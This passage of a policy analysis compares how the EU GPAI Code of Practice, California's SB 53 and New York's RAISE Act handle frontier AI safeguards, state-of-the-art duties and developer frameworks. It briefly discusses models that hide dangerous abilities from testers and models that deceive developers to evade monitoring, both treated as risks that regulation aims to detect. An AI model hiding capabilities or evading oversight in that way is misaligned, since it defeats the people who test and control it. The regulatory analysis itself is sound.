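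In the example, anyone with access to the model and the provider's test materials can check whether it has reached the thresholds. But the provider sets those thresholds, and another company's Tier 2 may describe something quite different. The code specifies safeguards against theft but only gives examples of safeguards against misuse.

Appendix 3 requires signatories to use state-of-the-art techniques to test how well their current safeguards resist attack. The more they rely on a safeguard, the more thorough the testing must be. The appendix does not set a pass mark or require a trial of the Tier 2 monitoring system before a Tier 2 model exists, though a signatory could learn a good deal by trying an early version on its Tier 1 model.

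The code does best on the last question, what must happen if the safeguard is missing. Measure 4.2 bars the provider from proceeding with an unacceptable risk, even inside the company, though the provider's own criteria determine when the rule applies. This is still an improvement on Article 55(1), which answered none of the four questions.

### The Commission's interpretation

In their opening statement, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the chairs asked the AI Office to supplement the code with continuing guidance on how to comply as the technology develops. Under the chapter's recitals, signatories should interpret the chapter in line with any AI Office guidance on the Act.

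On 28 October 2026 the European Commission's digital department published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a detailed study of how to interpret Commitment 8 and what providers should do first. Commitment 8 covers who in a company is responsible for managing systemic risk. The study analyses the commitment's wording, the surrounding text, related law and the commitment's purpose, and compares it with good practice in other safety-critical industries. It uses this analysis to set priorities for each of the three measures and to produce a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1.

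Measure 8.1 requires companies to assign four responsibilities: overseeing risk management, managing the risks, supporting and monitoring that work, and giving assurance that it is adequate. The study focuses on this measure because it finds that, within Commitment 8, this is the one that most needs clarification. Yet the code already describes an arrangement that will normally satisfy the measure, in which a board committee oversees risk and a senior executive with no responsibility for research or products monitors it. Measure 5.1 does not describe a safeguard that would be enough in the same way.

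Even so, clear responsibilities could help with readiness. In the two-tier example, an executive without a product deadline to meet could more easily insist that work on the monitoring system start early. Measure 8.2 would help by requiring appropriate staff, money, information and computing power for the job. But the executive would still have to decide what the system should do and how well it should work.

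The Commission does not appear to have published a companion study of the commitments on risk tiers, safety mitigations or security. Its other work on interpreting the chapter has dealt largely with testing and monitoring. The Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a workshop about who is qualified and independent enough to test models from outside, and the Commission's *Call for participants* invited experts to another workshop on evaluations. At the July taskforce meeting, the AI Office also discussed how companies could use information about real-world use in their risk assessments. In Digital Magazin's view, the Commission tends to fill gaps in the code through detailed work at meetings like this one.

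The AI Office is also learning how companies interpret the code. Its first formal requests for information covered safety, security, external evaluations and monitoring after release, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The Office could use the answers and the unredacted frameworks to compare how companies describe the safeguards for their next tier. It could publish guidance on how much detail a "high-level description" needs, and ask companies to estimate how long each safeguard will take to build alongside their forecast of when they will need it.

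## What does a duty to meet the state of the art demand?

Until the AI Office publishes more guidance, signatories have to rely mostly on two terms in the code's glossary, "state of the art" and "appropriate", to work out how good their tests and safeguards must be. The glossary, by Samwald and colleagues, defines the state of the art as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". It defines best practice as whatever the providers of the most capable models accept at the time as the best way to assess and reduce systemic risks.

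A provider that does what all its competitors do may therefore fall short of the state of the art. Suppose every leading company checks whether its models could help with a biological weapon by giving them a written virology exam. A university group then shows that supervised trials, in which novices attempt harmless laboratory tasks with a model's help, predict the danger much better. The exam is still best practice because the companies accept it, but the trials have a good claim to be the state of the art, even if no company has run one.

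### Where the code requires it

| Subject | Standard in the code |
|---|---|
| The framework as a whole, including updates (Measures 1.1 and 1.3) | State of the art |
| Model evaluations (Measure 3.2) | At least state of the art |
| Risk modelling, which means working out how a harm could come about (Measure 3.3) | At least state of the art |
| Estimates of how likely and how severe the harm is (Measure 3.4) | At least state of the art |
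| Elicitation, which means drawing out everything the model can do (Appendix 3.2) | At least state of the art |
| Tests of how well safety mitigations work (Appendix 3.3) | At least state of the art |
| Risk tiers and the safety margin (Measure 4.1) | Appropriate |
| Safety mitigations (Measure 5.1) | Appropriate |
| Security mitigations (Measure 6.2) | Appropriate, including the controls in Appendix 4 or equivalents |

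The code sets a higher standard for assessing how dangerous a model is than for making it less dangerous. For example, a provider must use the best techniques available to test a filter that blocks weapons advice, but the code does not expressly require the filter itself to be the best available.

The difference is smaller than it looks in the table. Under the glossary's definition, an appropriate measure can follow best practice, match the state of the art or be more innovative. According to the recitals, appropriate measures will often require at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can "conclusively" rule out the risk. Few providers could meet that condition for biological weapons. But the recitals only guide interpretation of the measures, and the word "often" leaves room for argument.

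The standard can also rise after a model's release. Under Measure 7.6, a material improvement in evaluation methods is one example of a change that can require a provider to update its Model Report. If a company releases a model in March and a better test in October shows the March results were badly wrong, the company has to revisit why it judged the risks acceptable. Under Measure 10.1, it must also be able to justify its choice of any best practice, state-of-the-art or more innovative method it relies on to comply.

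Article 55 of the EU AI Act, the statute behind the code, uses "state of the art" more narrowly, applying it only to the "standardised protocols and tools" for evaluating models. Being standardised and being state of the art can conflict, because by the time enough people agree on a standard protocol, researchers may well have found a better one.

### Industry consensus in California

The part of SB 53 that requires frameworks, California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, does not mention the state of the art. Besides formal standards, it refers only to "industry-consensus best practices". Under the same section, developers are "encouraged, but not required" to make disclosures that match or exceed industry best practices.

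This is close to what the EU code calls best practice, which the code's state of the art has to go beyond. In the virology example, a Californian developer could describe how it uses the written examination and leave out the novice trial until other companies had adopted it. A consensus also gives reluctant companies some influence over the standard. If three of five leading developers ran novice trials and two refused, it would be hard to say that the industry had agreed on the trials.

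Consensus has the advantage that outsiders can identify it. Stelling and colleagues compiled a rough map of industry precedent by reading companies' documents. Identifying the forefront is harder, because someone has to judge which of several competing methods is best.

### The older law

German technology law has dealt with this trade-off for decades. In August 1978 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled on the licensing of a fast-breeder nuclear reactor at Kalkar. The Atomic Energy Act allowed a licence only if the applicant had taken the necessary precautions "according to the state of science and technology", and a lower court doubted whether parliament could leave so much open. The Constitutional Court upheld the law, reasoning that an open phrase, unlike fixed rules, lets protection keep up with new knowledge.

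The court distinguished three standards that German statutes use:

- **Generally recognised rules of technology** are what most practitioners accept. Authorities and courts can establish them fairly easily, but they lag behind technical progress.
- **The state of technology** (*Stand der Technik*) is the front of technical development, whether or not most practitioners have accepted it. To apply it, authorities and courts have to enter into disputes between engineers.
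- **The state of science and technology** requires whatever precautions the latest scientific knowledge shows to be necessary. If nobody can build those precautions yet, the authority must refuse the licence.

California's consensus practices resemble the German standard of "generally recognised rules". The EU code's "state of the art" is closest to the German "state of technology", although the code's definition also mentions research. EU law gives its terms their own meaning, so the German standards do not bind the AI Office. But they show that "state of the art" is a familiar kind of legal term, and that a legislature can choose a stricter one.

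EU law also uses "state of the art" in a weaker way. Article 32 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, requires organisations to protect personal data with security "appropriate to the risk", taking into account the state of the art, the cost and the circumstances. Because the state of the art is only one of these factors, a small firm can argue that the most advanced technique would cost too much for the risk involved. The code's measures on evaluation don't list other factors to weigh against the state of the art. They require "at least" state-of-the-art methods, although the recitals make the degree of scrutiny proportionate to the risk.

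American negligence law gives a reason to require more than industry custom. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost coal barges in a gale off the New Jersey coast. Their captains would have heard a storm warning and could have taken shelter if they had had working radio receivers. Most tug owners did not supply radios, but Judge Learned Hand's court still held the tugs' owner liable. Hand wrote that a whole trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices", and that courts must ultimately decide what care requires.

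An AI developer that followed every industry-consensus practice could presumably lose a negligence case in the same way. But Hand's court decided that tugs needed radios only after the barges had sunk, and a rule meant to prevent catastrophes has to establish which safeguards are needed before one happens. Radios were also cheap and already on sale, so the judgment is no guide to safeguards that nobody has invented.

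### Who decides what counts

The code's definition leaves it unclear who decides where the forefront is. *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management*, a policy memo by Eder, Oueslati and colleagues (2026), makes the most detailed proposal. The memo has no legal force, but it has some credibility because one co-author, Marta Ziosi, was a vice-chair of a working group that drafted the code.

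Its starting point is that the Act and the code do not specify what makes a practice state of the art, who must take part in deciding, how to settle competing claims, or when new evidence should change what regulators expect. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) makes the broader criticism that the code gives too little practical guidance on turning its requirements for frameworks into effective risk management.

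The memo's main argument, which follows from the glossary, is that if best practice is what providers accept, anything "beyond" best practice cannot depend on their acceptance. Eder and colleagues conclude that the wider community of experts, including academics and civil society, must establish the state of the art through scientific debate. Anyone may advance it with sound evidence. The Future Society, one of the organisations behind the memo, writes in its summary, *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (2026), that this evidence could come from peer review, independent reproduction or a structured survey of experts.

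The memo proposes three criteria, which it bases on EU legal precedent:

1. **Availability.** Providers must be able to adopt the measure with existing technology. Its inventor need not publish every detail if doing so would create a security risk or make the measure less effective.
2. **Proportionality.** The measure should offer the best balance between effectiveness and burden. Where a risk is high or uncertain, the precautionary principle can justify a more demanding measure at greater cost.
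3. **Verifiability.** Independent experts must be able to check the claims made for the measure. This requires clear documentation and, where the evidence comes from experiments, results that others can reproduce.

The novice trial would probably meet the availability criterion, since companies could run one with existing models and laboratories. It would be verifiable if the university published its protocol and another group got similar results. Proportionality would be the hardest to settle. If a cheap automated test closely predicted the trial's results, it might be more proportionate, at least for a model that seemed far from dangerous. For a model close to the threshold, the memo's use of precaution would favour the trial. The two sides would still disagree, but they would have specific criteria to argue about.

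Eder and colleagues also propose a procedure. The first step is to monitor current practice for gaps, such as a new risk that existing tests do not cover. Anyone, including companies and academics, can then develop ways to fill a gap and share the evidence with the AI Office. Finally, the Office assesses the evidence, with help from the Scientific Panel of independent experts where necessary, and announces any change in the state of the art. The announcement matters most for companies because it would set a date from which they could no longer claim that the older method was good enough.

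To make this work, The Future Society lists five recommendations for the AI Office. It should:

- issue guidance on how to assess claims, including how to measure a safeguard's effectiveness
- create secure channels for submitting evidence
- give the Scientific Panel a formal role in disputed or important cases
- consult existing networks of experts regularly
- keep a register of current state-of-the-art measures, with restricted access to sensitive details

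The register would probably make the most practical difference. Providers can already learn about the state of the art through the signatories' taskforce, but with a register, researchers and companies outside the taskforce could also see what the Office expects. Companies might treat the listed measures as sufficient and stop looking for better ones. Frequent updates would reduce that risk but would take the Office a good deal of work.

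### What the AI Office has done so far

The AI Office does not appear to have adopted the memo's procedure or set up a register, though it has taken some steps in that direction. The European Commission's call for experts on external evaluators resembles the recommendation to use expert networks. But the code requires external evaluations, so the Office had reason to make the call even without the memo.

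The Scientific Panel also has some influence. In October 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said that the Commission draws on recommendations from the panel's 60 experts. She added that the Commission gives companies guidance on how to evaluate their models and how long this should take, according to Arab48's Arabic-language news report *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). This influence is not a formal role in deciding whether a particular method is state of the art.

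The taskforce's discussions may partly decide what signatories consider state of the art. Digital Watch's *EU advances GPAI framework with focus on forecasting systemic risks* reports that the taskforce used its third meeting to discuss how to write realistic scenarios for testing whether a model manipulates people, covering chatbots, other companies' applications and AI agents. Academics with a better method have no comparable way to get it recognised.

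### Could companies lower the standard by publishing less?

Leading developers have the most capable models, the most data about misuse and some of the best safety researchers. If the state of the art includes only methods that outsiders can see, a company could keep the standard low by keeping its best methods secret. It would not have to defend using an older method when its own published research described a better one, and its competitors would face no pressure to catch up.

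The memo's reply is that providers do not determine the state of the art, so they cannot keep it low by withholding what they know. This argument works well for methods that outsiders can develop themselves. A university can design a novice trial without any company's permission, and government institutes can look for ways round a published model's safeguards. Companies also have a commercial incentive to publish, since one that already uses a better method might want its competitors to have to pay for it too.

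The reply is weaker for methods that depend on access to a company's systems. Only the company can test a monitoring system on millions of real conversations, and experts cannot assess a result they have never heard of. A verifiability criterion could make this worse, because a highly effective secret method would fail it while a weaker public one passed.

The AI Office is better placed than outside experts to compare companies' evaluations, because signatories must describe in their Model Reports how they conducted and scored them, and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant one. If the Office noticed that one company's tests found dangers that another's missed, it could ask the second company why. It could not simply pass on the first company's method, because the Act protects confidential business information. The memo's secure channels and restricted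 register are meant to address this, but someone still has to negotiate how much each company reveals.

Whether a method has been published may matter less for the company that keeps it secret. The code's definition refers to the forefront of research and technology, and does not require a method to be public. The Office could therefore argue that a company falls below the state of the art if it has a better test in-house and does not use it, though the Office would first have to find out about the test.

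### When the best available method is not good enough

Sometimes no adequate method may exist, although the discussion so far assumes that one does and that the difficulty is identifying it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) maps areas where experts need to make more progress before they can reach a robust consensus, and deliberately proposes no solutions. For these problems, the state of the art may be the best of several methods that have not worked.

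Suppose a provider wants to know whether its new model hides dangerous abilities during tests. Researchers have trained ten models to do this, and the best available technique exposes seven of them. The provider applies the technique competently to its own model and finds nothing. If the ten models are representative, the technique would miss about three in ten models that hide such abilities.

The provider has still met the state-of-the-art clause. Appendix 3.2 requires it to use at least state-of-the-art techniques to minimise the risk that a model deceives its testers, and no better technique exists. The memo's criteria give the same result, because a method that nobody can yet adopt fails the availability test. The clause compares a provider's method with other methods and does not set a level of accuracy that the best one must reach.

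Appendix 3.1 also requires evaluations to have "external validity", meaning that their results are a good enough guide to how the model behaves outside the test. The AI Office could argue that a test with this failure rate does not qualify. But the glossary suggests that a provider can demonstrate external validity by documenting how the test differs from real conditions, which it can do without correcting the test's weaknesses.

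For safeguards, "appropriate" is arguably a stricter requirement than "state of the art", though it sounds looser. The best filter in the world may still let through half of all requests for help with a weapon. Such a filter would be state of the art, but hardly "suitable" for preventing an attack, as an appropriate measure must be. If no suitable filter exists, the provider cannot comply by building a better one later, and must instead withhold the model or restrict access to it.

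Measure 4.2 bars a signatory from proceeding with an unacceptable risk. In the example of hidden abilities, the required safety margin means that the provider would have to consider whether releasing the model would be acceptable if the test result were wrong. If it would not be, the provider must not release the model, even though it has used the best technique available. Without Measure 4.2 or a similar rule, the provider could report that it had met the state of the art and release the model.

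The strictest of the German standards combines the two duties. Under the Atomic Energy Act, an applicant could not get a licence by showing that it had used the best technology available if, according to current science, more was necessary. The Constitutional Court still accepted some residual risk, because requiring certainty that a technology could never cause harm would rule out almost any use of it. AI models will also carry some residual risk, since no evaluation will catch everything. Somebody therefore has to decide how much uncertainty is tolerable. The licensing authority decided this at Kalkar, while the code leaves the decision initially to the company that wants to release the model.

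## How do California and New York make a developer's own framework binding?

California also lets the developer decide how much risk is tolerable, but SB 53 makes the developer's written framework legally binding. Under the law's main provision, section 22757.12 of the Business and Professions Code, each large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. Almost any document on a website would satisfy the duties to write and publish. The duty to comply has more force because the Attorney General can sue a developer that breaks its own framework.

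American privacy law has worked in a similar way since the late 1990s, when the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency, began treating a company's breach of its own privacy policy as a deceptive practice. But the FTC could not use this approach against a company that had no policy. SB 53 avoids that problem by making the framework compulsory.

### Ten subjects and no minimum

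The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" ten subjects:

1. incorporating national standards, international standards and industry-consensus best practices
2. defining thresholds for dangerous capabilities and assessing whether a model has reached them
3. applying safeguards based on the results of those assessments
4. reviewing whether the safeguards are adequate when deciding to release a model or use it extensively inside the company
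5. using third parties to assess the risks and the safeguards
6. updating the framework
7. protecting unreleased model weights from theft or tampering
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
9. setting up internal governance to make sure that all this happens
10. managing the risks of internal use, including a model that gets round the company's oversight

SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it reviews the adequacy of its safeguards before a release. The law does not require the safeguards to be adequate, and it does not forbid the release if the review finds that they are inadequate.

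Suppose one developer writes in its framework, "We will not release a model that helps novices make pathogens until outside testers have tried for a month to get past our filter and failed." A competitor writes, "We apply safeguards in proportion to the risk, and our leadership reviews them before each release." Both then release equally dangerous models with the same untested filter. The first developer has broken the law by skipping the testing it promised, but its competitor probably has not.

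The Attorney General can argue that the law requires some minimum. AGORA's copy of the statute defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols" to manage, assess and mitigate catastrophic risks, and it allows a penalty for failing to publish a "compliant document". One sentence about proportionate safeguards is hardly a protocol, so a court might find that the competitor has not published a framework at all. But the competitor could probably fix this without strengthening its filter, by adding who reviews the safeguards, when they meet and which reports they read.

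SB 53 also requires less planning than the EU code. A developer may use "multiple-tiered thresholds", so it can set one that its models have not reached. It does not have to do so, or to forecast when a dangerous capability will arrive, or to describe safeguards for a model that does not exist yet.

### Changing the framework, and breaking it

SB 53 requires a developer to review its framework every year and to publish and justify any material change within 30 days, but not to announce the change in advance. A developer could therefore drop a promise on 1 March, release a model on 2 March and publish the new framework at the end of the month. The text does not settle whether the old version, the only one the public can see, still binds the developer in the meantime, though the Attorney General would presumably argue that it does.

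By the day it releases a new model, the developer must also publish a transparency report, which may be part of the model card that companies already issue. The report must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the role of outside evaluators and the other steps taken under the framework. Because the report isn't due before release day, outsiders may learn how the developer judged the risk only once the model is available.

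SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so a model that only the developer's staff use does not need a transparency report. The developer must instead send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses, and are exempt from disclosure under California's public records law.

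Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The section does not require them to send it to the state.

The penalty for breaking any of these duties depends on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million. That is at most 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large frontier developer. The Act does not define a single violation, so it is unclear whether a developer could be penalised more than once for a model that stays on the market for 100 days in breach of the framework.

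Employees may protect against a hidden breach better than the fine does. SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against staff who work on critical safety risks and who tell the Attorney General or a federal authority about a violation or a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk. An engineer who knows that a promised filter does not work could report this before the release. Large developers must also have an anonymous internal reporting channel.

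### What New York copied and what it changed

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it. According to Pozza and colleagues, she signed the final version on 27 March 2026. It replaces the original text with one that closely follows California's, including the same definitions of catastrophic risk and large frontier developer, the same ten subjects, the same yearly review, the same 30-day deadline for publishing changes and the same rules on redaction.

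The California statute differs from the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026).

| Subject | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| What the framework must do | Describe how the developer "approaches" the ten subjects | Describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" them |
| Reporting a critical safety incident | Within 15 days of discovering it | Within 72 hours of determining that it happened, or of having facts that support a reasonable belief that it did |
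| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | Every three months, or on a reasonable schedule the developer chooses | Every three months, or on a schedule the state office agrees to |
| Registration | None | A disclosure statement about the company and its owners, renewed at least every two years, and a share of the office's costs |
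| Power to make rules | Only to accept equivalent federal rules on incident reports | A general power to implement the Act |

Davis Polk, a law firm, adds that New York's Act has no whistleblower protections.

Pozza and colleagues write that the two states use the same language on frameworks, but New York's words "in detail" could matter. The competitor's sentence about proportionate safeguards arguably describes an approach, but not in detail, so New York's Attorney General would have a better case against the company than California's. Since most developers will presumably publish one framework for both states, New York's wording may also determine how much Californians can read. It still sets no minimum for the safeguard itself, because a developer can describe a weak filter in detail.

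The shorter deadline for incident reports does little to address safeguards that are not ready, because most reportable incidents involve harm that has already happened. In both states, for example, the theft of model weights is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. Developers must report an incident before anyone is hurt only when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such deception, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

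New York forbids a large frontier developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a current disclosure statement and paid its share of the office's costs. A developer that doesn't meet these requirements can owe $1,000 a day. The Act has no such ban for a developer that lacks safeguards.

### Can New York's new office decide what the safeguards are?

The RAISE Act creates an office within New York's Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* gives its name as the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, or DIGIT. Section 1429 of the Act authorises the office to adopt rules "to implement the provisions of this article as needed". It also lets the office "consider additional reporting or publication requirements" that would facilitate safety and transparency.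 The examples are information after an incident, plans and protocols for sharing, and sending frameworks to the office.

A lawyer for the office could argue that this power covers safeguards, because it is a general power to implement the Act, the Act requires developers to have protocols that mitigate catastrophic risk, and the examples are expressly not exhaustive. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* calls the power broad and notes that the department has led on cybersecurity regulation for almost a decade. The department's 2017 rules for financial companies specify particular controls, such as multi-factor authentication, so it is used to writing technical requirements.

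The opposing case seems stronger. A rule requiring every developer to fit a filter would not implement any provision of the Act, because none requires a particular safeguard or result. The only additional requirements the section mentions are reporting and publication. New York's courts have also stopped agencies from making policy under general powers. In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), the state's highest court struck down a health council's restrictions on indoor smoking, although the council had broad authority over public health. The council had struck its own balance between health and economic interests on a question that the legislature had repeatedly failed to settle. A developer could argue that DIGIT would be doing the same, particularly since lawmakers removed a substantive safety rule from this Act.

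The office can therefore probably decide what a framework must disclose, but not which safeguards a developer must have. DIGIT could still help with the readiness problem by defining "in detail" to mean that, for each threshold a model has not reached, the framework must state the planned safeguard, the date it should be ready and any test results so far. A developer that had not tested its safeguard would then have to say so publicly, or at least to the office.

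When the office made its first full-time hire in September 2026, Hochul said the state could go further and require safeguards like a "kill switch" (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). On the narrower reading of section 1429, such a requirement would need a new law.

The office does not appear to have proposed any rules by the start of December 2026. Its work so far has concerned filings. It opened a registration portal on 10 November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026), and large frontier developers must register by 1 January 2027. National Law Review reports that the office's guidance gives developers 30 days after the end of each quarter to submit their summaries of risk from internal use. The office hired its first full-time employee in September, so it may need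 time before it can write rules on how to describe a safeguard.

### What earlier bills would have required

Both states considered rules that did not depend on the developer's own promises. California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to take "reasonable care" to prevent unreasonable risks of critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack. It would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm, and required them to be able to shut the model down completely, roughly the kill switch that Hochul mentioned two years later.

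Under that bill, the two developers with the same untested filter would have been in the same legal position. A court would have judged both by what a careful developer would do, and a vague framework would have been no defence. Supporters could also argue that negligence law already applies this standard to other industries, and that it lets legislators require enough safety without naming a technique.

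Opponents replied that nobody yet knew what reasonable care meant for a danger that had not appeared. They said a developer might learn only in court that its tests fell short, and that a developer that published its model weights could not control what others did with them. In a July 2024 letter, Anthropic argued that the state should not dictate precautions while companies were still working out best practices, and should focus on holding them responsible for actual catastrophes. Anthropic later judged that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

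Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. His veto message objected that the bill regulated models by their size and cost, without considering whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. He said this could give the public a false sense of security while smaller, specialised models proved equally or more dangerous. SB 53, which he signed exactly a year later, also covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so his objection to regulating by size cannot by itself explain why he signed one bill and vetoed the other. The clearest difference between them is that SB 53 has no duty of care. Between the veto and the signing, a group of experts Newsom had convened published a report on frontier AI policy that put much of its emphasis on transparency, and SB 53's findings cite its recommendations.

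A July 2025 draft of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General make rules updating the definition of the developers the law covers, but not rules on the content of their safeguards. The final Act instead requires the Department of Technology to recommend changes to the definitions each year, starting by 1 January 2027, and leaves it to the legislature to act on them. An Attorney General could have kept up with the technology more quickly, but there is a fair argument that elected legislators should decide whom a law regulates.

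The original RAISE Act went further than SB 53. It required large developers to put "appropriate safeguards" in place before release and barred them from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also required a yearly independent audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The amendments removed all three provisions. Morrison Foerster notes that they also cut the maximum penalties, which had been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

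In a memorandum that Davis Wright Tremaine quotes, Hochul objected that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". This was a reasonable criticism of the ban, since the Act did not specify how much risk was unreasonable. But the amendments dealt with it by removing the ban, and the text that replaced it is no more specific about safeguards. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the governor reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace all of it with California's law, but the sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, kept several provisions. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) lists incident response, ownership disclosures, penalties and regulatory oversight as the subjects on which New York still adds to California's law.

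SB 53 and the RAISE Act leave ordinary negligence law in place, so people harmed by a model could still sue a developer that had followed its framework. SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act would have let the state act against an unreasonable risk before anyone was hurt. To act that early now, an Attorney General has to find a broken promise, a misleading statement or a defect in the developer's paperwork.

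### Federal preemption in December 2026

A valid federal law overrides, or preempts, state laws that conflict with it. Congress could therefore replace both Acts, and SB 53 expressly does not apply wherever federal law preempts it. As of early December 2026, Congress has passed no such law.

The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The Trump administration then tried to limit state laws without Congress. Executive Order 14365, signed in December 2025, directed the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and withheld some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. The Justice Department set up the task force in January, but National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built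 in Real Time* reported in May that several other steps had stalled.

In March 2026 the White House proposed to Congress that states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026). In July the FTC asked for comments on a draft policy statement under which federal rules would implicitly preempt conflicting state laws like Colorado's AI Act. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that none of these measures is a statute. EPIC, a privacy organisation, argues that neither the president nor the FTC has the power to cancel a state law. No court has settled the question for AI, because Colorado rewrote its Act before any judge ruled on the lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department.

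Political pressure has had more effect than the legal arguments, at least in Utah. In February the White House wrote to the state senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill requiring large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. The bill then died in the senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

The most relevant bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. As introduced, it would bar states from placing new substantive obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting, the subjects that make up most of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that federal law would instead require developers to write their own plans for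 managing severe risks and submit them to review by independent verification organisations.

On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised bill that would keep state laws in force where they protect people more than the federal law does. Obernolte has not yet agreed to the changes, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Those majorities improve the prospects of Trahan's version but are short of the two-thirds needed in each house to override a presidential veto.

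If her version passed, someone would have to decide which law is more protective. This is easy for incident reports, because a 72-hour deadline is stricter than a 15-day one. It is much harder when a state law requires a detailed description of safeguards and a federal law requires a shorter plan and an outside review.

The arguments for and against preemption are partly about speed. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association said at a debate on 1 December that companies need a consistent national standard. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the Utah bill, objected to another proposal to suspend state laws for three years, a period he called "a lifetime in AI". Schruers's concern applies less to these two Acts than to state AI laws in general, because New York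 copied so much from California. A developer can meet both incident deadlines by reporting every incident within 72 hours.

### A developer with nine months' notice

Suppose that in January 2027 a large frontier developer expects to have a model by October that can guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen. It plans to use an untested filter to block requests for such help. The developer has signed the EU code and offers its models in Europe, California and New York.

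| Question | EU, as a signatory to the code | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must it write down that it expects the capability in October? | Yes, if this is beyond the highest tier its models have reached. A range of dates is enough | No | No, unless DIGIT makes a rule requiring it |
| Must it write down which safeguard it will use? | Yes, in a high-level description for each tier | Only how it "approaches" applying safeguards | How it "handles" applying safeguards, "in detail" |
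| Must it disclose that the filter is untested? | Not expressly in January. By release, its Model Report must describe its safeguards and their limits | Not expressly, but it must not mislead anyone about how it manages the risk | The same as in California, unless DIGIT requires more |
| May it use the model internally in October without a working filter? | Only if it determines that the risk is acceptable | Yes, unless its own framework forbids this. It must send the state a summary of any assessment of the risk | The same as in California, if it has registered |
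| May it release the model without a working filter? | Only if it determines that the risk is acceptable, with a safety margin, and justifies this in detail | Yes, unless its own framework forbids this. It must publish a summary of its risk assessment | The same as in California, if it has registered |
| May it weaken its framework first? | Yes, if the new criteria are still appropriate. It must send the AI Office the new version within five business days | Yes, if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days | The same as in California |

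If the developer's framework promises a month of outside testing before release, the developer must not release the model in October. If it does, it could owe up to $1 million in each state for a first violation. If the framework promises only proportionate safeguards, the developer could probably release the model in both states, but it would risk negligence claims if somebody used the model to cause harm.

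The EU code is stricter because the developer must make and defend a decision about the risk, even if its framework is vague. A developer whose model helps novices make pathogens would find it hard to justify releasing the model without a working filter, and the AI Office could challenge its reasoning. The developer could instead limit access to a few vetted laboratories, if it could show that this made the risk acceptable.

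The developer's position in October depends heavily on what it does in January. Under the EU code, it must at least put its forecast and its planned safeguard in the same document, where the AI Office can see that the filter needs testing soon. California and New York do not require the forecast, so if the developer announces in October that its filter is not ready, officials in both states may not know that it had nine months to test it.

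## Can standards and revised codes arrive in time?

California and New York require developers to describe how they incorporate national and international standards, and the EU's legislators intended the Code of Practice to serve only until a harmonised standard replaced it. But as of December 2026, a developer with nine months' notice of a dangerous capability probably would not find the right safeguard in a standard. The main AI standards describe how a company should organise its work on risk, and none appears to specify a safeguard for a particular dangerous capability.

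### What the existing standards cover

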